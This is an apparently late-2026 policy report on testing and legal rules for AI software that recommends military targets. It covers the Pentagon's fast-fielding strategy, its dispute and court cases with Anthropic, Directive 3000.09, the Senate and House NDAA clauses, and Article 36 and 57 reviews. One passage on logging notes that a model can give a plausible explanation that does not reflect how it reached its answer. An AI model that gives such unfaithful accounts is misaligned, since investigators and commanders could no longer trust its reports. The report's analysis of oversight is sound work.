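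Basumallik and colleagues describe China as pursuing AI capabilities that rival those of the United States, and the White House says competitors use such systems with little regard for human oversight. But neither the strategy nor the memorandum shows how quickly China puts new models into service, so they give no reason to think that keeping up requires fielding models within 30 days rather than 90.

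Before the strategy existed, Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, warned that it was "risky" to hurry systems into the field for fear of losing to China, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He said some would not work as intended and the enemy would try to counter them. Kane and Chaudhry add that advantage depends more on how widely a military can use a technology than on who fields it first. On that view, a model that reaches headquarters in a month gives less advantage if it takes two years to reach trained units.

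In his strategy, Hegseth asks the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning a mismatch between what people want from a system and what it does. He does not say how he compared the two risks. The best argument for his view is that better software could save lives on both sides, by finding launchers before they fire or by detecting civilians near a target. A force that keeps using an old model for six months after a better one becomes available makes avoidable mistakes during that time.

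The harm from delaying a new model depends on how likely the model is to be better. In a hypothetical example, a force at war uses software that makes 30 wrong nominations a day. A new model has a 90 per cent chance of reducing this to 10 and a 10 per cent chance of raising it to 80. The war lasts another 60 days.

| Choice | Average number of wrong nominations prevented |
|---|---|
| Field the model at once and keep it | 780 |
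| Test for ten days, then field it only if it is better | 900 |
| Test for 30 days, then field it only if it is better | 540 |
| Field it at once, but discover a bad model and withdraw it after ten days | 1,030 |

If the test gives the right answer, ten days of testing prevents more mistakes than immediate fielding, but a month of testing prevents fewer. A long test can therefore do harm in wartime, as supporters of speed argue. In peacetime, when nobody strikes the nominated targets, the longer test does very little harm. The strategy's instruction that officials approach risk "as if we were at war" applies in both cases.

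Immediate fielding does best in the table if the force can find and remove a bad model quickly, which is the idea behind learning through use. The Department of War wants to put AI in operators' hands, collect feedback within "days not years" and send out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Tests also miss problems. For example, Palantir gave Maven the ability to recheck the intelligence behind a target only after the strike on the school in Minab.

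But a force learns about a model's errors through use only if someone finds out which outputs were wrong. After Minab, commanders went months without ordering the usual intelligence review. If users cannot see a model's mistakes, the fourth choice in the table becomes the first. Even when they do see them, people may have died in the strikes that revealed the fault, whereas a planted error in an exercise harms no one.

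Kane and Chaudhry argue that if nobody has identified a model's faults, operators learn not to trust it and bypass it in the field. This objection should matter even to someone who cares only about speed. They cite no case of this happening with a language model, but some evidence supports the argument. Test pilots switched off DARPA's dogfighting program when it flew in ways they did not expect, and West Point cadets were more willing to follow an adviser described as well tested. Poor testing can also lead people to trust a system too much, as when staff at Central Command reportedly relied on Maven for a check it did not make. Counting how many units have received a model would not reveal either problem.

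The complaint about old rules has the widest support. Shanahan recalled that older military software received upgrades in blocks every couple of years, which left time for several rounds of tests. Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of many barriers "long overdue" and agree that testing a system once and then using it indefinitely makes no sense for generative models. Wallin of CNAS also worries about getting "bogged down in process". He said a system that handles personnel matters needs very different tests from a weapon.

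A waiver removes an unsuitable rule but does not provide a better one. If a rule demands a two-year test for software that changes every month, the board can quickly waive it, but someone still has to design the ten-day test that should replace it. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook provides much of the method for designing such tests, but it is only advisory. The binding framework that Congress ordered may not exist until 17 months after the board received its power to waive rules.

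The case for a 30-day target is strongest for low-risk office work and for small updates that testers can check by rerunning old cases. It is weakest for a new kind of targeting tool in peacetime, because a mistake could kill people later and a delay would do little harm now.

### Anthropic's two limits

Software companies normally forbid some uses of their products, and Anthropic did so with the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts both sides accept. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave the public, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

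In late 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. On mass surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible forms of it that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei said the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

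Neither of Anthropic's limits prevented Claude from helping a person choose targets. Central Command could use it in Maven because officers still approved the strikes. The limits would therefore not have prevented the decision-support errors discussed so far, such as a false summary of a target's file or a badly ranked list.

Hegseth replied that the government decides how to use its tools within the law. At a meeting on 24 February he called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use a different law to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The supply chain risk designation is intended for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems.

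Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the label the same day. The war with Iran began a day later, while Claude was still part of Maven.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute summarises the Pentagon's case well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that missions depend on creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected officials to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception, but an officer facing an incoming missile cannot wait for the company to answer.

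The technical evidence makes the danger of a sudden shutdown in the middle of an operation look smaller, because Anthropic could not alter a deployed model or shut one down. But it also shows that the limits were a weak safeguard. They were promises in a contract that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and because the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, it could not directly see whether anyone had broken them.

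The two sides were partly answering different questions. One was whether Claude is reliable enough to select and attack targets alone. That is a matter for testing, and the January strategy's standard clause, "any lawful use", does not settle it, because a model can be bad at a lawful use. The other was who has the authority to decide which uses are allowed, and there are good reasons for an elected government, not a company, to have the final say. But if suppliers may no longer rule out uses they consider unsafe, the Pentagon has to find the unsafe uses itself, which makes its own tests more important.

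### Two courts and eight suppliers

The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, and on 27 August she issued a final judgment in its favour on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the law on supply chain risks. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned of hidden biases and changes in the model's behaviour. Lin noted that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new Claude model before operational use, and that the government's record contained no discussion of why these tests would miss such faults.

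The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave more weight to the military's judgement. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the court contrasted "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had enough evidence that Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

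In May, the judges came close to raising the problem of testing. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas said that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Both points are reasons to test every new version, but they apply to every supplier, not just Anthropic. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque.

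On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Vincent reported on 21 October that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning of a threat to all defence contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Lin's ruling remained in effect after the September decision but does not oblige the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic.

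The Pentagon has meanwhile found other suppliers. On 1 May it raised the number of companies allowed to provide frontier models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. By September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

Having eight suppliers makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one company's terms, but it also means more testing. If each supplier released a new model every three months, testers would have 32 models to test a year, about one every 11 days. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has not added evaluation facilities, staff or legal capacity to match. Changing suppliers also makes earlier results less useful. Officers who have learned to spot Claude's typical mistakes may miss those of its replacement, and testers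 cannot use the officers' exercises with Claude to determine how many they would miss.

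## Directive 3000.09 and the bill to require human judgement in law

Under Directive 3000.09, the armed forces may need approval from three senior Pentagon officials to put a substantially different algorithm into an autonomous weapon. The directive covers only weapon systems, so they do not need that approval for software that recommends targets. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days, but by early December the department had published no replacement. The Senate Armed Services Committee has meanwhile tried to require human judgement in law, and parts of its bill would apply to decision support.

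### What the directive requires of weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which engage only the targets an operator has selected. A homing missile fired at a particular ship is semi-autonomous. The services must design both kinds so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department does not define "appropriate", and the directive does not require a person to approve each target. Before the 2023 update, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 text does not contain it either.

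A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That is hard to reconcile with the directive itself, which sets conditions for weapons that select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator".

Weapons of both kinds must pass realistic developmental and operational tests, including tests against an enemy who adapts. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended, and that it stops or asks for further instructions if it cannot. Operators must be able to see what the weapon is doing and switch its functions off. If engineers change the software after operational testing, testers must check that critical safety features still work. The Department of Defense sets no maximum error rate. It wants unintended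 engagements reduced to "acceptable levels", but says this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing.

Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research, and the three officials review test results, training and a completed legal review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised defensive systems, such as those that shoot down missiles fired at a ship. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

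There is little public evidence of how strict these reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department would say little about them nine months after the update. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

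### Why software that recommends targets falls outside

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so whether it covers a piece of software depends more on whether the software is part of a weapon than on what it does. The Department of Defense counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if its software finds possible targets, alerts an operator to them or ranks them, as long as the operator makes the selection. An air defence battery that ranks three incoming aircraft and prompts a soldier to fire must therefore meet the rules on testing, displays and human judgement, but planning software at a headquarters could rank three buildings in much the same way without having to meet any of them.

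Testing the weapon that carries out the strike doesn't close this gap. If software wrongly marks the wholesaler's truck as a rocket launcher and an officer approves the strike, the missile must have passed its tests, but those tests concern whether it can hit the truck the officer chose. The directive defines an unintended engagement mainly as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Planners intended to hit the building in Minab, although they were wrong about what it was. Arguably, then, a missile that destroys a school because of a false record has worked as the directive requires.

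Some other duties apply to decision support, including the Pentagon's ethical principles and the rules on accrediting models. But no senior official has to confirm, before the software is fielded, that a targeting team can exercise judgement while using it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute the lack of scrutiny to a presumption that software preserves human judgement if it only shapes the use of force rather than carrying it out.

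### The overdue revision and the new targeting doctrine

The 90-day period in Trump's order ended on 3 September. The Pentagon may have finished a new directive without releasing it, but the 2023 version is still the only public one, and nobody outside the department can say whether a new one would cover decision support. Tan argued in July that the definitions needed an update but not an overhaul.

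Work on autonomous weapons has continued in the meantime. A 30 November memo set a 7 January deadline for sending Trump a nominee to lead a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had worried that haste would weaken the rules. In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks of a revision that compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. He requested answers to six questions by 26 June. According to the Office of Senator Gallego, these included how the new directive would prevent autonomous or AI-enabled systems from firing on American troops, and whether an enemy might deliberately cause an accident so that allies would withdraw access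 to their bases or airspace. He had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the aircraft experiments and, while at the Pentagon, on the 2023 update, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons and that the existing text could accommodate new technology. But he saw a role for Congress in making a human decision central to the use of force. The two men's concerns are compatible, because a military can insist on a reliable missile while paying much less attention to how the target was chosen.

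Bloomberg reported in June that the Pentagon had also changed its targeting doctrine. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language summary from a Russian state outlet, relays the main points. Under current rules, people initiate actions. The revised doctrine allows for a later move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control, and suggests that the speed of war and rivals' progress might require fully autonomous systems. The Joint Staff confirmed that it had changed the doctrine after several years of study.

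Russian state media have an interest in making American policy look reckless, so the wording they report may not be exact. Even by their account, the doctrine permits a future change but does not order one now. The current rule that people initiate actions also does little to protect human judgement in decision support, because an officer who spends ten seconds approving each of sixty targets still complies with it.

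### The Senate committee's clauses

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defence bill on 10 June and approved it 18 to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). Its AI provisions largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the draft. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, sets out the main clauses and notes that the committee also endorsed wider use of autonomous weapons. The table combines Liang's account with the one from NOTUS.

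| Clause | What it would require | Does it reach decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Appropriate levels of judgement, including when AI helps to plan attacks | Yes |
| Ultimate human responsibility | Design and use that enable people to exercise responsibility for force | Probably, where the software contributes to a strike |
| Means to intervene | Supervision, a way to stop the system, manual control and monitoring data | Mostly suited to weapons |
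| Records | The data and logic behind target selection | Well suited to it, if the bill's definitions cover such software |
| Senior review | The existing reviews under Directive 3000.09, made law | No |
| Realistic testing | Proof that systems work as expected against adaptive enemies | Uncertain; the standard comes from rules for weapons |
| Incident repository | Data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Uncertain; reporting duties centre on autonomous weapons |

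The committee's bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement. This is the bill's clearest extension to decision support, because planning software need not be part of a weapon. But NOTUS notes that the bill does not detail what that judgement would look like. The Pentagon could say that its officers already approve every strike, and Congress would have no agreed standard for disputing that this is enough.

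The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" comes partly from Senator Mark Kelly. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that his provision aims to keep authority over lethal force with people. The phrase could mean only that someone takes the blame, and the department already holds that responsibility "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". The clause's requirement that systems enable people to exercise responsibility is more useful. An officer who had ten seconds and no access to the evidence could argue that the department had not used the system in a way that enabled them to exercise it.

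*Means to intervene.* A stop button on an autonomous weapon can prevent a strike that is already under way. It adds little to decision support, where an officer can simply decline a recommendation. The officer is more likely to need a way to pause the whole list after finding one bad record, while analysts look for others like it. The officer would also need the authority to slow a campaign, which software cannot provide.

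A record of target selection could answer some of the open questions about Minab if it showed which version of the software ran, which data it used, and what the officer opened and changed. A log of only the final approval would show who was responsible, but not whether they had been able to exercise any judgement.

The testing clause adopts the directive's requirement for realistic conditions and puts the Pentagon's operational testing office in charge, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. If the clause covered targeting software, testers would have to test the software against decoys and false signals as well as stored images.

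Reports of near misses are especially valuable for decision support because they show errors that people caught. They can also help to estimate how many errors got through. Suppose reviewers report 12 wrong targets in a month, and exercises with planted errors have shown that they catch about 60 per cent. The software probably produced about 20 wrong targets that month, and roughly eight passed review. Without the exercises, the same 12 reports could mean either that the software was poor or that the reviewers were unusually alert. Staff would also need protection when they reported mistakes, because otherwise a unit with no reports might just have staff who were afraid to make them.

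The committee would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, so software might still help to choose what a nuclear weapon would hit. Another section, from Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, would make the Pentagon assess whether using AI erodes essential military skills. Those skills matter for review because an analyst who has stopped identifying vehicles by eye will find it harder to notice when the software is wrong.

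### The House version and the negotiated bill

The House Armed Services Committee took a different approach to decision support. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the committee would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, in response to concern about AI-generated target lists. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". Liang notes, though, that the House would leave more of the content to the Pentagon. The policy would cover planning software by name, but the department would decide how demanding the policy should be.

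A subcommittee draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, also contains a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, along with a framework for deploying new models rapidly. The public one-page summary of the full bill, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA*, says the bill will speed up work on autonomous systems and does not mention human judgement.

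Outside groups wanted Congress to do more. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed the steps in Congress in July but found important gaps in the protection of civilians. In October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, urged lawmakers to put strong limits in the final bill so that the department would protect safety and ethics and meet its legal obligations. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, saw both chambers' versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

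The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from the House and Senate versions. The committee did not say in its announcement whether the clauses on human judgement, intervention and target records survived, or whether the directive must now cover planning. None of these points can be treated as settled yet, and the bill still has to pass both chambers and go to the president.

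Some testing provisions survived in the negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). They cover regional test hubs, an alternative testing route for selected programmes, and the operational testing office's deputy directors and annual reports. The alternative route also appeared in the committee's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). These provisions could increase the capacity to test targeting software, but they would not on their own require anyone to test it before use.

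### Does a person's approval preserve judgement?

The Pentagon and the Senate committee both rely on a person to keep control of decisions that software has helped to make. Witnesses at the congressional hearing on 16 September, which Oliverio covered, doubted that this was enough, and the cases support their doubt. A senior officer reportedly had to approve each target in the campaign that hit Minab, and a soldier confirmed a false track on the Patriot system.

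An approval shows judgement only if the officer would have rejected the target had it been wrong. In a hypothetical example, two officers each receive 1,000 nominations, 50 of them wrong, and each rejects 50. The first rejects targets roughly at random, so about 48 of the 950 approved targets are wrong, the same 5 per cent as before. The second rejects 30 wrong targets and 20 correct ones, which leaves 20 wrong targets among the 950, or about 2 per cent. Both officers could truthfully report that they had used their authority to refuse 50 times, so a rule that counted approvals or refusals would treat them the same. An exercise with planted errors could show the difference between them.

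Commanders can also exercise judgement earlier by setting limits, which may prevent more mistakes than the officer at the end of the process does. But a general rule works only for dangers that someone foresaw. A commander planning the war in Iran could not have exempted the school in Minab without knowing it was a school, and somebody had to look at that building to find that out.

A person who must approve a strike may be able to stop a bad one, but the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not guarantee them the time, evidence or authority to do so.

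### Proposals for American rules on decision support

Rosen and Anderson-Samways would add more specific duties to Directive 3000.09. They want a named accountable person for each engagement, careful review of each target, readable logs of how a system reached its output, and a compulsory legal review of decision-support software.

Naming one person in the record would make it harder for everyone to assume that someone else had checked. But it could also put the blame on the most junior officer who handled the file, while nobody questioned the general who ordered a thousand targets a day. To avoid this, the record could name whoever set the pace and the accepted error rate, as well as whoever approved the target.

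The proposal to review each target at each stage would take the most staff time. For a list of 1,000 targets, half an hour at each of three stages would take 1,500 hours, or a ten-hour day for 150 people. That is many more than the 20-person Maven team but a small fraction of the 2,000 people in the 2003 targeting cell, so if the workloads were similar, careful review would keep most of the saving. Each target would need 90 minutes of checking, and reviewers could work on different targets in parallel, but a mobile launcher could be gone by the time its review was finished.

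Logs cost less, but their usefulness depends on what they record. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the system's written reasoning preserved, and they ask suppliers to provide faithful reasoning, meaning reasoning that reflects how the model reached its answer. A model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect this process. Investigators would therefore also need the inputs, so they could rerun the case with one fact changed. If removing the record identifying a building as a factory made no difference to the building's ranking, an explanation that relied on that record would be false.

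A legal review before fielding would let lawyers ask about error rates while there was still time to act on the answer. They would have to review each use separately, since the same language model might summarise leave requests in one office and target files in another. They would also need to repeat the review when a use changed substantially, but reviewing every monthly update from scratch would probably turn the process into a formality.

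### The case for relying on existing law

The Pentagon holds that existing rules already fully cover these tools. Commanders must obey the law of war and their rules of engagement whatever the source of a target. They remain responsible for the decision, and superiors can discipline them for carelessness. On this view, a special rule for AI would add paperwork but no new duty. It could also lead officers to avoid software that detects civilians, because using it would trigger another review.

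A requirement to review every output would also be too broad, because it would cover weather forecasts, fuel estimates and the sorting of thousands of hours of drone footage. If a person had to watch all the footage after the software had scanned it, the software would save no time. The law might also become outdated quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that new technology could overtake a policy within six months.

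This argument is decisive against a rule that treats every output alike, but weaker against one limited to outputs that propose a person or place for attack or forecast civilian harm. For the drone footage, testers could check a random sample of what the software discarded, while officers examined the few vehicles it proposed to strike. A duty to measure errors and keep records would also go out of date more slowly than a rule about a particular kind of model.

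Existing law leaves a gap because it mainly governs what a commander does with the information available, and an honest mistake about a target is often not a crime. If nobody has measured a system's error rate, a commander may reasonably believe a score of 87 per cent even though such scores are right only half the time. Punishing that commander would be unfair, but excusing the commander would leave the error in place for the next strike. Command responsibility depends on facts that testers have to supply before the war and investigators have to recover after the strike. Current American policy does not require either task in nearly as much detail for decision support as it does for weapons.

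## International rules and the positions of other militaries and campaign groups

No treaty deals specifically with military decision-support systems, but existing law applies to their use. Many states must review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, and commanders must take precautions in every attack. Governments have also called for testing and human judgement in declarations on military AI, but none is legally binding. The United Nations talks that might produce binding rules cover only autonomous weapons. In November 2026 states extended the talks for two years without agreeing to negotiate a treaty.

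### The duty to review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A legal review can therefore end in approval, rejection or approval with conditions. For example, a state might approve a missile for use against ships at sea but not against a building in a crowded town.

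More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, according to Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*. The United States and Israel have not joined, but both conduct reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

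Buchan argues that a narrower duty binds these states anyway. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, states must "ensure respect" for international humanitarian law, and a state can hardly do that if it fields a weapon without checking whether its forces can use it lawfully. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, takes a similar view. But the narrower duty would require a check only by the time a weapon is fielded, whereas Article 36 requires review from the study stage, when a fault is cheaper to fix.

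Article 36 does not specify who must do the review, so it could be a standing committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser. Buchan doubts that a commander in the field could review complex AI, because reviewers have to understand how developers trained the system and what its tests showed, and the engineers may be thousands of miles away. This complicates Shanahan's idea of testing updates within combat units, because if an update changes how the software picks targets, someone also has to decide whether the earlier legal approval still holds.

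### Is decision-support software a "means or method"?

The protocol's drafters did not define "weapon", "means" or "method", so states can disagree about whether Article 36 covers software that only makes recommendations.

The case for including decision-support software in the review draws on both the wording and the purpose of the rule. If the drafters had been concerned only with physical weapons, they would not have needed the word "method". A method is a way of fighting, and an army that draws up its target list with software like Lavender is arguably fighting in a new way, even with old bombs. The purpose of the review also supports including the software, because two armies could fire identical missiles and kill very different people if their software nominated different targets, and a review of the missile would not detect that difference.

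Reviews of cyber weapons also offer some precedent, because those weapons consist of code. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* draws on those reviews for legal and practical guidance on AI. The comparison is limited because a cyber weapon can itself damage a computer or a power station, while a decision-support system's list of names has no effect until a person acts on it.

Those who would exclude decision support from weapons reviews can point out that a person still decides whether to act on its recommendations. They can also argue that the duty to review would have no clear limit, since maps, radios and weather forecasts all influence attacks, and new maps do not go through weapons reviews. Few states are known to review even their weapons, and lawyers who had to examine thousands of software updates might do every review badly. The law also still requires a commander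 who acts on a bad recommendation to take precautions.

A sensible middle position is to review software according to what its output is used for. Software that proposes a person or building for attack, or forecasts how many civilians would die, would need a review, while a fuel calculator would not. This would answer the objection about maps, but states would still classify their own software. A state that wanted to avoid a review could call almost any targeting tool a database, as the Israeli military does with Lavender. The test would therefore have to depend on how officers use the output, regardless of what the supplier or the army calls the product.

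Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* proposes considering legality throughout a system's life as well as at the formal review. This approach suits software that changes after approval, but it would need more lawyers than most armed forces have.

### What a review would have to test

Article 36 requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be prohibited in "some or all circumstances", so a single accuracy figure is of little use to a reviewer. In the launcher example, the software marks 90 per cent of launchers and 1 per cent of other trucks in both districts. Launchers make up 48 per cent of the marked trucks in one district and 8 per cent in the other, where launchers are rarer.

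Suppose the reviewers want at least nine out of ten marked trucks to be launchers before an officer may rely on the mark. At the same rates, the software would meet this standard only where at least about one truck in 11 carries a launcher. A convoy leaving a missile base might have that many launchers, but the traffic in a town would not.

The reviewers could instead require a second source of evidence. Suppose an independent check confirms 90 per cent of the launchers that the software marks and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the other trucks it marks. About 94 per cent of the trucks that pass both steps in the first district would be launchers. The share would be about 62 per cent in the second district, where only one truck in 1,000 carries a launcher. The reviewers could approve the combination for the first district and refuse it for the second, but they would need test results for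 both the software and the check. The real shares would be lower if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

Humanitarian law sets no permitted error rate, so the nine-in-ten standard is invented. The law does prohibit attacks using a means or method whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that attackers cannot limit effects they cannot anticipate, so they need rigorous tests of how a system behaves in different places and how its behaviour may change. It adds that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

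A review would also have to cover the software's users. If approval depends on an officer checking each target against a second source, the reviewers need evidence that officers can make these checks at the expected pace. Otherwise the condition exists only on paper, much like the rule that analysts must independently examine each name Lavender generates.

### Precautions in attack

Article 57 of the same protocol applies during operations. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm, and cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The duty to verify a target is the same regardless of who or what nominated it, so it applies whether or not a decision-support system counts as a "means or method".

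The Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* identifies Article 57 as one of the few clear signs that humanitarian law assumes a person is responsible. The legal purpose of the officer's approval is therefore to verify the target and weigh the harm. Approval does not serve that purpose if the officer has no means of doing either.

Most of the argument is about what counts as "feasible", which depends on the circumstances at the time, including operational constraints. An officer with a minute before a launcher fires cannot make all the checks that would be possible before striking a barracks. Human Rights Watch accepts this, but argues that a military cannot create time pressure and then use it as an excuse. On this view, a force that chose to strike 1,000 targets on the first day of a war could not use the number of targets to excuse a missed check.

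The argument is strong for fixed sites in a war that the attacker planned. It is weaker where speed has its own military purpose, such as destroying missiles before the enemy can move them, because the law lets commanders take military considerations into account. A court would probably need to know whether the attacker could have acted more slowly and what it would have lost by doing so.

The duty can also favour the use of AI. If a tool can compare each target with public maps in a few seconds, a force will find it harder to argue that the comparison was not feasible. Because a force can test its software in peacetime, a commander who goes to war without knowing how often the software is wrong may struggle to show that nothing more could have been done.

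### Declarations on military AI

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general, including decision support. It calls for legal reviews, rigorous testing within well-defined uses, and a way to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, but endorsing it creates no legal duty. Kahn and colleagues note that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. These include Britain and Australia but not China or Russia.

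Under the declaration's training clause, states should train people who use or approve the use of military AI so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". The training should help them make judgements that fit the context and should reduce the risk of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite the clause as a sign that diplomats, like researchers, pay more attention to automation bias than to algorithm aversion. An officer who understood a system's limitations would be less prone to both. However, the clause does not require anyone to measure whether the training works, so a state could comply by giving its officers a slide presentation.

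The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which also cover decision support, have produced a second series of documents. The first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, produced a call to action that the United States and China supported. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles on human responsibility, testing and training. Neither the United States nor China signed. Support has fallen as the commitments have become more specific, although relations between the United States and its allies had also worsened by the third summit.

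Human Rights Watch credits such initiatives with raising awareness, but objects that vague language about "responsibility" may obscure duties states already have under international law. "Responsible" use could mean reviewing each target for ten seconds or for half an hour.

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, also addresses military AI, but its resolutions on the subject do not bind states. The main UN process that covers decision support falls under resolution 80/58, on AI in the military domain. States, companies and campaign groups met under it in Geneva in June 2026 for informal exchanges, where Human Rights Watch asked states to develop common good practice on testing, legal reviews and investigations after strikes. The process has so far produced discussion but no rules. A separate resolution, 80/57, covers autonomous weapons. It reaffirms that nobody may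 use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and recognises that new technology might help to protect civilians in some circumstances.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

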